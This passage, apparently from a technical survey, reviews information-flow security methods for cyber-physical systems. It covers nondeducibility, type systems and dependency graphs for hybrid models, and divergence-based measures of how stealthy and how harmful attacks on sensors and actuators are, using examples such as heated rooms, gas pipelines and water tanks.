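In the pipeline, nondeducibility protects A and C, but it is dangerous if the plant's operator is the one who cannot deduce its state. An operator who cannot distinguish normal operation from an attack has no reason to intervene. Howser and McMillin (2017), in *Using Information-Flow Methods to Analyze the Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore treat disrupted information flow as an integrity weakness, alongside the usual concern that secrets will leak.

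Multiple security domain nondeducibility (MSDND) applies to a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "the speed is right" and "the speed is wrong". The pair is MSDND secure from an agent if the agent cannot evaluate either statement in any possible state of the system. *Secure Algorithms for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kimball and McMillin, 2015) illustrates this with Schrödinger's cat, which is either alive or dead in a closed box. The cat's health is MSDND secure from someone outside the box but not from someone inside.

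*Multiple security domain nondeducibility in cyber-physical systems* (Howser, 2014) developed the definition for a car that several parties can control. The driver normally controls it, but the traction control system may override the driver on a slippery road, and a roadside assistance company can take over remotely. The car obeys only one of them at a time, or none if it is broken. When the car stops responding, the driver knows that someone or something else is in control, but can't tell whether the cause is the traction control system working as intended, a remote command or a fault. An attacker who takes over the company's network could use this uncertainty to avoid detection.

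Howser overstates the difference from Sutherland's nondeducibility by claiming that it fails here because it divides the system into two separate sides and the driver cannot evaluate the necessary statements. Sutherland's condition, as Halpern and O'Neill write it, compares possible worlds and does not require the observer to evaluate anything. Among the worlds where the driver has lost control, each possible cause is compatible with everything the driver sees, so the condition holds. The group mainly adds a new purpose, using nondeducibility to find facts that someone ought to be able to learn but can't.

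The group's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) summarises an analysis that found two attack routines. The first was about ten times as complex as the second, better-known one, which changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. *Using Information Flow Methods to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (Howser, 2015) models an attack on rotor speed using a less sensitive centrifuge, a cream separator in an ice cream factory.

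In normal operation, a sensor on the separator reports to a controller, the controller reports to a monitor, and a human operator reads the monitor. The attacker places a virus between the sensor and the controller. Howser's proof uses a logic of belief, information transfer and trust. In this logic, a device believing a report means only that it treats the report as true. The key rule is that an agent believes a report it receives from a source it trusts.

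The proof considers the case where the speed is right and the case where it is wrong. In both, the sensor reports the speed correctly to the virus, the virus reports to the controller that all is well, and the controller believes it. The monitor and the operator rely on the controller, so when the speed is wrong, they are deceived too. At the separator, the speed is not MSDND secure, because the sensor there reads it correctly.

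It follows from the proof that an operator who walks over to the separator and reads its speed gauge will discover the attack, because the virus does not control that gauge. Howser and McMillin's general advice in *A Modal Model of Stuxnet Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* is to modify the system until the attack is no longer MSDND secure.

Physical laws can help check reports that nobody can verify by reading a gauge. Howser's dissertation uses conservation of energy to examine false reports of power supplied to a smart grid. Thudimilla and McMillin ask in *Multiple Security Domain Nondeducibility Air Traffic Surveillance Systems* (2017) what extra information, combined with the physics of flight, would reveal the true state of an air traffic system when its reports are unreliable.

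The equation that exposes A's and C's actions to B can also expose a false meter reading. If the true flows are 1, 1 and 2 and an attacker reports fc as 1.5, the readings no longer balance, but they balance again if the attacker also reports fa as 0.5. The check therefore fails if the attacker can alter enough readings to keep the equation true.

### What event models leave out

Akella defends the coarse flow levels by arguing that the analysis concerns whether a change follows an event, not how large the change is. But the model can miss a small change entirely. Suppose that fa = fb = k/2 and fc = k, and that A raises its flow by 0.2k while C does nothing. B's flow falls to 0.3k, a change that any reasonably accurate meter would detect. If the model rounds each flow to the nearest of its three levels, it registers no change, because 0.7k and 0.3k both round to k/2. A model with five levels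 would detect this change but miss smaller ones.

The cream separator model is even coarser. It represents the rotor's speed only as right or wrong, so it does not distinguish a rotor running one per cent too fast from one running at twice the proper speed. The model is detailed enough to show how a false report deceives an operator, but not to calculate how far an attacker could push the speed before the quality of the cream revealed the attack.

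Leaving time out of a model can hide a leak even if the flows are right. Real gas is compressible, and a disturbance travels along a pipe at roughly 400 metres per second. If A's valve is 40 kilometres from B's meter and C's is 80 kilometres away, a change at A reaches B after about 100 seconds and a change at C after about 200. If B knows when the change was made, perhaps because A and C always trade on the hour, the delay shows which one acted. Akella's equation has no delay, so in that model B can never tell whether A or C acted.

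Howser's dissertation also models the FREEDM smart grid. Bohrer and Platzer later found an information leak in the grid that an earlier verified event model had missed because it left out the physical dynamics.

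## Type systems and dependency graphs for differential equations, 2013–2021

Prabhakar and Köpf included the differential equations that the event models had left out. They wrote a hybrid system as a program and checked it with a type system, which labels every variable and tests each instruction against fixed rules before the program runs. Volpano and colleagues had designed a type system of this kind for ordinary programs in 1996. The label is high for the source and everything it may affect, and low for everything that an observer sees or a designer wants to protect.

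### Two runs with different inputs

The programs have two basic instructions. A jump gives every state variable a new value at once. A flow,

⟨x₁′ = e₁, …, xₙ′ = eₙ, b⟩,

lets the state variables follow differential equations for as long as the condition b holds. Sequences, if-then-else branches and while loops combine these instructions into larger programs.

An input signal σ gives the value of every input at each jump and throughout each flow, which also fixes how long each flow lasts. From an initial state x, the program then has at most one run. It has none if σ would continue a flow after b has become false. The signal σ is valid for x if a run exists, and Φ(σ, x) is the course of the state variables in that run. Write low(·) for the low part of a state or signal. Prabhakar and Köpf define noninterference by two conditions, which must hold for all initial states x and y and all input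 signals σ and ρ with low(x) = low(y) and low(σ) = low(ρ):

1. σ is valid for x exactly when ρ is valid for y.
2. If both are valid, low(Φ(σ, x)) = low(Φ(ρ, y)).

Condition 2 is the usual comparison of two runs, except that the high parts of the initial states may differ as well as the high inputs. Condition 1 catches leaks through timing. Suppose a heater warms a room at a secret rate u while a public clock t runs, and the flow must end before the room reaches 20 degrees:

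⟨x′ = u, t′ = 1, x < 20⟩

Here u and x are high and t is low. The clock always runs at the same rate, so condition 2 holds. But if the room starts at 10 degrees, a half-hour flow is valid when u is 10 degrees an hour and invalid when u is 30. Someone who sees from the clock that the flow lasted half an hour can rule out the stronger heater, so condition 1 correctly fails.

The definition requires deterministic programs, because Φ has to be a function. A controller that may either brake or accelerate must therefore take that choice from an input. Both runs make the same choice if that input is low, while the choice becomes part of the source if the input is high.

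### Checking an equation like an assignment

The assignment l := h copies a high value into a low variable, so the type system rejects it. The reverse, h := l, is harmless. A program can also leak h without copying it:

if h = 1 then l := 1 else l := 0

To prevent this, the condition of a branch or loop must have a label no higher than that of any variable set inside it.

The rule for flows combines both requirements. An expression has the highest label of any variable in it. With low < high, a flow passes if

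label(eᵢ) ≤ label(xᵢ) for every i, and

label(b) ≤ label(xᵢ) for every i.

The first line treats the equation xᵢ′ = eᵢ exactly like the assignment xᵢ := eᵢ. The second treats b like the condition of a loop, because b limits how long all the variables evolve. The heater example fails on the second line because b contains the high variable x and t is low.

Prabhakar and Köpf prove that checking each equation separately is enough, even though all the variables in a flow change together. If every equation passes, a high variable cannot affect a low one through a chain of equations, because the equations for the low variables contain only low variables and low inputs and so form a closed system. This system has a unique solution for given inputs and starting values, so the low variables agree throughout any two runs with the same low inputs and low starting values. Since b is also low, it holds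 in both runs or in neither, which gives condition 1.

The rest of the proof goes through the program instruction by instruction. At a branch or loop, the condition is low, so both runs take the same path. For two instructions in sequence, the proof also requires that one run completes the first instruction exactly when the other does, so that they start the second together.

Every program that passes is noninterfering, but the check also rejects some noninterfering programs. The simplest example is l′ = h − h, where l stays constant whatever the value of h, but the expression is high because it contains h. A tool could simplify such expressions first, but that would not help with the two-wheeled robot, whose wheel speeds cancel even though no single equation simplifies. For simplification to help there, someone would have to rewrite the model in terms of the sum and difference of the speeds.

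A more practical false alarm arises because every jump and flow must list all the state variables. Suppose a program contains a thermostat that reads a high temperature and a public clock. When the thermostat chooses whether to heat, each branch must also set the clock, even if only to its current value. A high condition then controls a low variable, so the program fails the check even though the clock does not depend on the temperature.

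### One label for every feedback loop

In the two-room example, the heater command u is high because it is the source. The equation for x₁ contains u, so x₁ must be high. The equation for x₂ contains x₁, so x₂ must also be high in any valid labelling.

The constraint also runs the other way, because the equation for x₁ contains x₂:

label(x₁) ≤ label(x₂) ≤ label(x₁).

The two temperatures must therefore share a label even if neither room has a heater. All the variables on any feedback loop must likewise share a label. In a building where heat passes between neighbouring rooms, if one room's temperature is labelled high, the temperature of every connected room must be labelled high too.

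Prabhakar and Köpf describe the same restriction in terms of matrices. For a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu, the rules require A and B to be block triangular when the variables are ordered with the high ones first. The lower left block of each matrix must be zero, so that no high variable appears in the equation for a low variable. The matrix A for the two rooms has no zeros, so both temperatures belong to one block.

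Plants without loops do better. Suppose an upper tank drains into a lower one and a pump adds water to the lower tank at a rate u:

x₁′ = −ax₁

x₂′ = ax₁ − bx₂ + u

If u is high, x₂ must be high, but x₁ can stay low. The type system thus confirms that the pump never affects the upper tank.

However, loops are common because heat conduction, electrical currents and contact forces all act in both directions. A loop disappears from the model only where the modeller treats one side as fixed, as with the outdoor temperature in the two-room equations. If that temperature were a variable that the rooms warmed very slightly, every house in the street would need the same label.

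For a plant with a single set of linear equations, these rejections are rarely mistakes. Every labelling fails only if a route leads from the source to the protected variable, and by van der Woude's theorem such a route almost always carries a real influence if the parameters are independent. More precise rules could therefore accept few additional plants except those where influences cancel exactly, because the rejections come from the strictness of noninterference itself.

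Prabhakar and Köpf acknowledged that noninterference is often too strict in practice. They planned to adapt two relaxations from software security. Declassification specifies which parts of a secret may leak, and quantification limits how much may leak.

### A dependency graph for Simulink models

The 2013 paper includes no tool and no case study. Engineers in industry also seldom write their models as hybrid programs. Many draw them in Simulink, a block-diagram tool from MathWorks, and Stateflow, its extension for state machines. Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues built a checker for such models in *Detecting Security Leaks in Hybrid Systems with Information Flow Analysis* (2019).

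The checker treats a model as several hybrid automata running in parallel. A hybrid automaton is a state machine whose states, called modes, each have their own differential equations and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the machine is in that mode. Each transition between modes has a guard, a condition that determines when it can occur, and may reset some variables.

In the paper's running example, the first automaton makes x₁ grow at rate u or 2u and resets it to zero at a threshold. The second makes x₂ grow at rate 1 and resets it when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 20. The equation for x₂ does not contain x₁, but x₁ affects when x₂ resets. The rules therefore require label(u) ≤ label(x₁) ≤ label(x₂), and four of the eight possible labellings satisfy this.

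Nguyen and colleagues use the same definition of noninterference as Prabhakar and Köpf but omit the validity condition, because they assume every input signal produces a run. Each of their rules becomes one or more constraints of the form label(p) ≤ label(q), where p and q are parts of the model such as variables, expressions, guards and modes. The checker builds a graph with a node for each part and an arrow from p to q for each constraint. Two more nodes represent the labels high and low. A path from high to low is a violation, and the checker prints it so the designer can see which parts of the model are responsible.

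The user can leave some variables unlabelled. Because all nodes on a cycle must share a label, the checker can infer some of the missing labels from the graph, and it prompts the user for the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues analyse parallel automata by building a graph for each automaton and joining the graphs at shared variables. The usual method instead flattens the automata into a single automaton with a mode for every combination of the original modes, so ten thermostats with two modes each would become one automaton with 1,024 modes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if each automaton is noninterfering and all of them agree on the labels of the shared variables, the whole system is noninterfering. Their analysis is a graph search, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the unflattened model.

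This approach also removes the false alarm about the thermostat and the clock. They are separate automata that share no variables, so they can have different labels.

The rules for transitions are less convincing. They permit a high guard if the transition resets no low variable and the low variables have the same equations before and after it. Such a transition can still leak information later if the machine's subsequent behavior depends on its mode. The rules therefore require any transition that follows a high one to be high too, except a transition straight back to the previous mode.

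As printed, that exception seems to allow a leak. Suppose l is low and grows at a rate of 1 in each of three modes, A, B and C, and h is a secret constant. When l passes 5, the machine moves from A to B if h is positive and from A to C otherwise. It returns to A from B when l passes 7 and from C when l passes 9, and both returns reset l to zero. Anyone who watches l can therefore tell whether h is positive. Yet the rules accept the model, because the transitions out of A change neither l nor its equation, and those out of B and C lead directly back to A. The soundness proof assumes that the requirement holds for every pair of consecutive transitions, so it doesn't account for the exception. Removing the exception would close this gap.

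### The pipeline and the smart grid again

Nguyen and colleagues tested the checker on the gas pipeline and the FREEDM smart grid. Their version of the pipeline is based on the gas dispute of 2005, with the European Union as A, Ukraine as B and Russia as C. The model has a one-mode plant and three controllers, with four modes each for A and B and two for C. That makes 11 modes in total, or 32 combinations if the model is flattened.

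B's variables are low and all the others are high. The checker rejects the model because the guards in B's controller depend on the change in A's demand. Unlike Akella's model, this one includes the time gas takes to travel. Gas that A no longer needs reaches B sooner than gas from C does, so B can tell from the timing that A's demand has changed. If the user leaves B's variables unlabelled, the checker infers that they must all be high.

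The leak arises in the controllers. In the plant's equations, the volume of gas in each section changes at that section's flow rate, which stays constant until a controller changes it. No section's equation contains another section's flow. The conservation law that exposed A and C in Akella's arithmetic appears only as a safety requirement, fₐ + f_b ≤ f_c. The pipeline case therefore does not test how the checker handles physical coupling.

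The smart-grid model comes from Bohrer and Platzer, who had analysed it with proofs in their own logic. Nguyen and colleagues call that logic impressive but too demanding for larger systems. In the model, two neighbouring transformers, each with a battery, pass power to each other and trade with a larger grid. Six machines with two modes each describe the batteries, the transfers and the plant, and combining them would give 64 modes. Only the power exchanged with the larger grid is low (publicly observable).

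The checker finds two kinds of leak. One is an assignment that computes the grid power from each transformer's demand, renewable supply and power draw, all of which are high-security. The other is a set of guards that depend on the batteries' charge. An observer who sees the grid power keep rising can infer that at least one battery is full.

Nguyen and colleagues chose both systems because earlier work had already analysed them for leaks. The results are good evidence that the checker finds known leaks in models that engineers could plausibly draw. They provide little evidence about false alarms, since the checker rejects both models and both do leak. The paper reports no running times, and the benefit of avoiding flattening would be hard to see in models this small.

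### Following direct flows in a single run

*A Semantic Framework for Direct Information Flows in Hybrid-Dynamic Systems* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021) extended taint tracking to hybrid programs. Taint tracking marks secret values as tainted, along with every value computed from a tainted one. It works on a single run, whereas a monitor that watches one run cannot check noninterference, which is a property of pairs of runs.

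Taint tracking follows direct flows, in which the program computes one value from another, but ignores indirect flows, in which a value only determines which branch the program takes. To define what a tracker should guarantee, Amir-Mohammadian adapts explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe and colleagues introduced for discrete programs in 2016. The property is defined by running the program from some state, then repeating the same steps with other secrets without evaluating the branch conditions again. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if the observer sees the same results whatever the secret is.

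Neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other, as two short programs prove:

if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2

if h = 0 then l := h else l := 0

The first program violates noninterference because it reveals whether h is zero, but it satisfies explicit secrecy because each branch assigns a constant. The second program is noninterfering because it always sets l to zero, but it violates explicit secrecy because one branch copies h.

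The tracker examines the solution of each differential equation and blocks the run if the formula for a low variable contains anything tainted. It therefore treats influence through the plant's equations as direct, however many equations lie in between. In the two-room example, the formula for x₂ contains the heater command, so the tracker would detect the heater's effect. Many plants have equations with no closed-form solution, and Amir-Mohammadian gives no procedure for them.

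However, the tracker would miss the heater's effect through the fan in room 2, because the heater only determines which branch that fan's controller takes.

Amir-Mohammadian proves that if the tracker allows a program to run from a given state, the program satisfies explicit secrecy in that state, and applies the method to a model of the European Train Control System. In the model, a train may travel as far as position m. At each step, the controller sets the acceleration to −b if the train is less than distance s from m, and to c otherwise. It must act again within time d. The train's position, speed and acceleration and a timer are public, while m, s, b, c and d are secret. According to the analysis, b and c leak directly because the controller copies them into the acceleration, but m, s and d do not leak directly.

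But m and s still leak indirectly. An observer who sees the train start to brake knows that it has just passed the position m − s. If the train is moving at 50 metres per second and the controller steps are a tenth of a second apart, the observer learns m − s to within five metres.

The tracker protects b and c by blocking the command that would reveal them. Stopping the program is a reasonable way to prevent a leak in ordinary software, but a train keeps moving when its controller stops. Amir-Mohammadian also describes an instruction that deliberately releases a value. A designer could use this instruction to let the train run.

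### Fewer false alarms in digital designs

In software, many dependency paths can never occur because their steps require conflicting conditions. In *Information Flow Analysis of Combined Simulink/Stateflow Models*, Mikulcak, Göthel and colleagues (2019) rule out such paths in models that change only in discrete time steps. They collect the conditions, including timing, under which information could follow a path, and use a model checker to determine whether the Stateflow controller can ever satisfy them. In a car model with a shared bus, they checked that no information flows from the odometer to the brakes. Analyzing the conditions without the controller was also sound on this example, but far less precise.

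A shared bus is hard to analyze because it carries secret and public data at different times. Becker-Kupczok and Herber, in *Symbolic Execution for Precise Information Flow Analysis of Timed Concurrent Systems*, point out that an analysis without timing will always classify such a system as insecure. Suppose one process alternates between writing public and secret data to the bus, and sets a flag to show which it has written. Another process copies the bus to a public output only when the flag marks the data as public. The dependency graph has a path from the secret data through the bus to the output, but no run sends secret data along the whole path.

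Their analysis covers designs in SystemC, a C++ library for modelling hardware and software together. It explores the orders in which the processes can run, tracking some values exactly and treating the rest as unknown. The user had to choose which values to track, which took considerable expertise. Becker-Kupczok, Ernst and Herber automated that choice in *Automated Abstraction Refinement for Information Flow Security in Embedded Systems* (2026).

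The new analysis starts by tracking only constants. If it reaches a branch it cannot decide, it estimates how far the alternatives diverge. One method counts the states reachable from some of the alternatives but not from all. Another, which takes less computation, checks whether the choice changes which processes are waiting or what they are waiting for. If the divergence is large, the analysis tracks the values that decide the branch and starts again.

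If the finished dependency graph contains a path from high to low, the analysis looks for conditions that control the path, such as the flag in the bus example, and tracks the values they depend on. If this removes the path, the analysis keeps the added tracking. It reports a possible violation only when no promising values remain to track.

Becker-Kupczok and colleagues tried this on four models of shared buses, all of them secure:

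| Model | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 24 states, false alarm | 79 or 147 states, secure |
| Many Slots | 15 states, false alarm | 36 states, secure |
| Arbiter | 43 states, false alarm | 48 states, secure |
| Transmitters | 3,528,620 states, out of memory | 170 states, secure |

The two figures for Priorities come from two ways of combining the changes for different paths. With refinement, every analysis took less than a third of a second. The results show that tracking a few well-chosen values can remove false alarms with little computing time, but four small models are not enough to show how the method would perform on an industrial design.

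These models contain processes, events and delays but no differential equations and no plant. If two controllers interacted only through the temperature of a room, the analysis would find no dependency between them.

Adding the room to the graph would reveal the dependency, but tracking flags and time slots would not remove it. A bus can keep public and secret data apart because each new value replaces the last. But a room retains heat, so if a secret process and a public one take turns controlling the same heater, the temperature during the public turn still depends on what the secret process did before. That effect fades exponentially but never reaches zero in the exact equations.

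## Measuring influence by statistical divergence and worst-case gain, from 2016

Exact tests give the same result whether a thin partition or a metre of foam separates the two rooms, so they fail many plants in which one component barely affects another. Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa (2017), in *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems*, gave this as a reason to measure interference instead. An attacker might push a process slightly off course without serious consequences, but noninterference treats this the same as any other violation.

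Control theorists use a worst-case gain to measure how far the source moves a protected variable. Weerakkody and colleagues proposed a statistical divergence to measure how clearly the source's effect shows up in sensor readings.

### How far the heater can move room 2

Let k = 0.1 and h = 1 per hour, and let the device in room 1 heat or cool at any rate u between −1 and 1 degrees per hour. Compare a run under some course of u with a run in which the device stays off, and let x₁ and x₂ now stand for the differences between the two runs. Their sum s = x₁ + x₂ and their gap d = x₁ − x₂ obey separate equations:

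s′ = −s + u

d′ = −1.2d + u

If u stays at 1, s settles at 1 and d at 1/1.2, or 5/6. So x₁ settles at 11/12, about 0.917 degrees, and x₂ at 1/12, about 0.083.

No other choice of u over time moves x₂ further. A brief pulse of heat, enough to warm room 1 by one degree, changes x₂ by (e^(−t) − e^(−1.2t))/2 after t hours, which is never negative. The effects of past commands add up, so x₂ is highest when every command has been at its maximum. Integrating the formula over all t gives ½(1 − 1/1.2) = 1/12. By the same reasoning, x₁ is at most 11/12.

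For any stable linear plant x′ = Ax + Ed with protected variable y = Cx, the worst-case gain is

∫₀^∞ |Ce^(At)E| dt.

The worst-case gain is the largest possible change in y when the source changes by at most one unit. It is zero exactly when the source passes the derivative test, so noninterference is the special case of zero gain. In the two rooms, the gain equals k/(h(h + 2k)), which falls to about 0.01 if k is 0.01. Unlike the exact test, it distinguishes the foam from the partition, and a designer could set a limit on it as a confinement policy.

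### How clearly the effect shows

A change of 0.083 degrees may be invisible on a cheap thermometer. Weerakkody and colleagues therefore compare the probability distributions of sensor readings with and without the attacker's input. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) dy.

For each reading y, the logarithm compares how likely y is under p with how likely it is under q, and the integral averages this over readings drawn from p. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are the same. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

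Let p be the distribution of the whole sequence of readings from step 0 to step T under attack, and q the distribution of the same sequence in normal operation. Weerakkody and colleagues define the information flow from attacker to sensors as

D(p‖q)/(T + 1),

the average divergence per step. In a system without noise, it is zero if the attack leaves the readings unchanged and infinite otherwise. The measure can therefore grade an influence only where noise partly hides it.

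The measure is called causal because it compares what happens with and without the attacker's input. Most earlier measures of information flow in software were associative, meaning they quantified correlation. For example, if the heater is always on, mutual information is zero because a constant cannot be correlated with anything. Yet the heater still warms room 2. The causal measure detects this influence and, like noninterference, ignores correlations due to a common cause, such as sunshine.

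Suppose a thermometer in room 2 has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees on each reading. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by μ have divergence μ²/(2σ²). At steady state under u = 1, μ is 1/12 of a degree, so the divergence is (1/12)²/(2 × 0.5²) = 1/72, or about 0.014 nats per reading. The same thermometer in room 1 would give 1.68 nats, 121 times as much.

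With one reading in room 2, the best test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time detects the heater only 7 per cent of the time. But the divergences of independent readings add up, so the detection rate rises to 51 per cent with 100 readings and 95 per cent with 400, which take less than seven hours at one a minute. In room 1, four readings are enough.

Weerakkody and colleagues take the general link between divergence and detection from a theorem in earlier work by Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta. If the information flow is ε, detectors that miss an attack with at most some fixed probability can have a false-alarm probability that falls like e^(−εn) as the number of readings n grows. It can fall no faster if the readings' long-run averages converge. For the thermometer in room 2, the probability falls by a factor of e every 72 readings.

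This rate holds only in the long run. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) warns that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over a finite period. In the two rooms, the rate gives an estimated false-alarm probability of e^(−400/72), or 0.4 per cent, after 400 readings, but the best test that detects the heater 95 per cent of the time raises false alarms 4.6 per cent of the time.

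### Designs that expose an attack

Some attacks produce no information flow. Suppose an attacker controls both the heater in room 1 and the device in room 2 that heats or cools at rate v. The only thermometer is in room 2. The attacker can heat room 1 and hide the attack by setting v = −kx₁, the same feedback that decoupled room 2 from the heater.

Weerakkody and colleagues prove that, given enough time steps, an attack like this exists if and only if the system is not left invertible. In a left-invertible system, different attacks from the same starting state always produce different outputs. A second thermometer, in room 1, would make the two rooms left invertible as long as the attacker could not falsify its readings. A designer can use the theorem to check whether the present sensors are enough to rule out a perfectly hidden attack.

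They also give a formula for attacks chosen without looking at the sensor readings. An operator can predict each reading with a Kalman filter, which estimates a plant's state from noisy measurements. The residual is the actual reading minus the prediction. After rescaling so that residuals have variance 1 when there is no attack, the information flow is half the average squared shift that the attack causes in the residuals. Earlier studies modeled stealthy attacks by limiting the size of this shift, and the formula converts those limits into limits on detectability.

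Other attacks stay hidden only while the defender behaves predictably. In a replay attack, an attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back later, so they look normal. For a common kind of feedback controller, Weerakkody and colleagues prove that the information flow from a replay attack tends to zero if a certain matrix combining the controller and the filter is stable.

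The defender can respond by adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to the actuator commands. A recording differs from genuine readings because it contains the response to an old watermark instead of the current one. The information flow then stays above a bound, and both this bound and the extra control cost grow in proportion to the watermark's variance. In simulations of a vehicle moving along a line, Weerakkody and colleagues used a watermark that raised the control cost by 40 per cent. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, the information flow fell to zero without the watermark and stayed above the bound with it.

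Sinopoli, Kar and Datta, in *Information Flow Analysis for Cyber-Physical Security*, turn these results into design advice. If an attack is stealthy whatever the defender does, the defender needs more degrees of freedom, such as extra sensors. If it is stealthy only under the current control policy, the defender should change the policy and accept some loss of performance.

In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the controller predicts the next sensor reading under each of two hypotheses about its sensors. It then chooses the input that maximizes the divergence between the two predictions while keeping the plant safe under both hypotheses. A larger divergence lets evidence accumulate faster.

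### What an attacker can do to the water in a tank

Divergence measures the effect on sensors, while Rothstein Morris and colleagues measure the effect on the process itself. They model a plant and its controller as one deterministic machine that runs in cycles. In each cycle, sensors measure physical quantities, the controller computes a command, an actuator applies it and the process responds. An attacker can set some of the sensor readings or commands to any value in every cycle, but cannot change the controller's logic.

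The system has n-process integrity if any two states that differ only in what the attacker controls lead to the same values of the process variables after n cycles. This is noninterference applied to integrity. Rothstein Morris and colleagues measure the severity of a violation by counting the different values of the process variables that the attacker can force after n cycles. A count above one means integrity fails.

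In their case study, two tanks drain at constant rates v₁ and v₂. A single hose supplies water at rate w, which is at least v₁ + v₂, and can fill only one tank at a time. The controller fills tank 1 if its level is below a threshold. Otherwise it fills tank 2 if that tank is low, and if neither is low it closes the hose. Given enough cycles, three attackers could do the following:

| Attacker controls | Effect on tank 1 | Effect on tank 2 |
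|---|---|---|
| the hose command | can empty it or fill it to the top | can empty it or fill it to the top |
| the level reading of tank 2 | none | can empty it or fill it to the top |
| the level reading of tank 1 | can empty it or fill it to the top | can empty it |

The level sensor on tank 1 matters more than the one on tank 2, though they look equally important, because the controller always serves tank 1 first. An attacker who keeps reporting that tank 1 is low can therefore starve tank 2 of water. The tanks exchange no water, so this influence passes entirely through the controller and the shared hose.

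Rothstein Morris and colleagues redesign the controller to alternate between the tanks when both readings are low. They argue informally that the attacker can then no longer empty tank 2, but this is true only if the hose is strong enough. If the attacker always reports tank 1 as low, tank 2 gets the hose every second cycle once it is low, so it gains w and loses 2v₂ every two cycles. With v₁ = 1, v₂ = 3 and w = 4, the hose meets the paper's requirement, but tank 2 still loses two units every two cycles and eventually runs dry. The redesign works if w is also at least 2v₂.

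The count is a crude measure of harm. An attacker who can choose among a thousand levels within a millimetre has a count of a thousand, compared with two for an attacker who can only choose between an empty tank and a full one. Rothstein Morris and colleagues therefore check separately whether an attacker can reach a critical state, and they report ranges of levels instead of counts. For the two rooms, the corresponding range is −1/12 to 1/12. The researchers suspect that their measure is related to the divergence, but say that the exact relationship is not evident.

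### Harm that the sensors barely show

A large effect on the process can be hard to detect. Suppose room 2 contains a vaccine whose spoilage depends on the total warmth it has received, x₃, where x₃′ = x₂. Under u = 1, x₂ never rises by more than 1/12 of a degree, but x₃ grows without limit, rising by about 83 degree-hours in 1,000 hours. The worst-case gain from the heater is 1/12 to x₂ and infinite to x₃.

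An operator who took a reading every minute would notice the heater long before then, but a patient attacker can make it harder to detect by turning it down. Halving u halves the rate of harm and cuts the divergence to a quarter. Suppose the attacker limits the total divergence to 0.1 nats over the whole attack. The best test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would then detect the attack only about 12 per cent of the time. Within that limit, the attacker can add about 0.9 degree-hours in 1,000 hours, or 9 degree-hours in 100,000 hours. For a fixed total divergence, the harm grows with the square root of the time available.

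The divergence can also rise while the physical effect stays the same. Replacing the thermometer with one ten times as precise raises it from 0.014 to 1.4 nats per reading, although the room is no warmer and the vaccine is in no worse condition.

The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with seven water tanks. The operator monitors tank 1 but cares about the level in tank 6. An attacker controls a pump that sends a tenth of its water to tank 1 and the rest to tank 2, which feeds tank 6. From one step to the next, tank 1 keeps about 87 per cent of a disturbance because its controller corrects the rest, while tank 6 keeps 99.9 per cent. A fluctuating attack therefore stays below the alarm threshold at tank 1 but causes a large error in tank 6, where the disturbance accumulates.

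Gains that take detection into account can reveal such weaknesses. One such measure, the output-to-output gain, is the largest total squared error an attacker can cause in the variable that matters while keeping the total squared residual below a threshold. It is infinite if the system has an unstable zero, which lets a growing attack signal leave the monitored output unchanged. Anand and colleagues note that also limiting the attack's total energy makes the result finite for any stable closed loop. They add that an attack need not be infinitely strong to cause infinite harm. In the vaccine example, a constant u is enough.

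Computing these gains usually requires semidefinite programming, a form of optimization that takes a lot of computation for large systems. For positive systems, in which nonnegative inputs and starting values keep every variable nonnegative, one version reduces to a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The two rooms are a positive system, which is why a constant command at full strength was the worst case there.

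### How much harm stealth allows

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, prove a limit on harm for a given level of stealth. An attacker replaces the actuator commands of a noisy linear plant, and the operator may use any detection method. The attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that reliably catches it can make its false-alarm probability fall faster than e^(−εn). Harm is the extra mean squared error in the operator's predictions of the sensor outputs. For a plant with one sensor, let r be this extra error divided by the variance of the normal residuals. Every ε-stealthy attack then satisfies

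½(r − ln(1 + r)) ≤ ε.

If ε is zero, r must be zero, so a perfectly stealthy attacker causes no harm of this kind. But the limit on r rises steeply from there, because it is close to 2√ε when ε is small. An ε of 0.01 allows r to reach 0.21, and an ε a hundred times smaller, 0.0001, still allows 0.02.

Bai and colleagues also construct an attack that reaches the limit whenever the plant is right invertible, meaning that suitable commands can produce any desired pattern of outputs. The attack makes the residuals look like ordinary noise with a slightly larger variance. Random disturbances are much harder to detect than constant ones. A constant shift of one-sixth of a standard deviation, like the heater's effect on the thermometer in room 2, has a divergence of 0.014 nats per reading, while extra random noise with the same mean square has a divergence of only about 0.0002 nats. The attacker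 needs to know the plant's parameters and the normal command, but knowing more about the plant's state would not make the attack more harmful.

The theorem does not guarantee the vaccine's safety, because the vaccine's accumulated warmth affects no sensor. The theorem assumes that the plant has no invariant zeros, which implies that the sensors reveal the plant's whole state over time, and it counts only errors in predicted sensor outputs.

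Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, instead fix how far the attacker wants to disturb the state of a stable one-variable plant and find the smallest divergence per step that this disturbance requires. The best attack puts most of its effect at the frequencies where the output already fluctuates most. If the output fluctuates equally at all frequencies, the smallest divergence is again ½(r − ln(1 + r)), where r is now the variance that the attack adds to the output divided by the output's normal variance.

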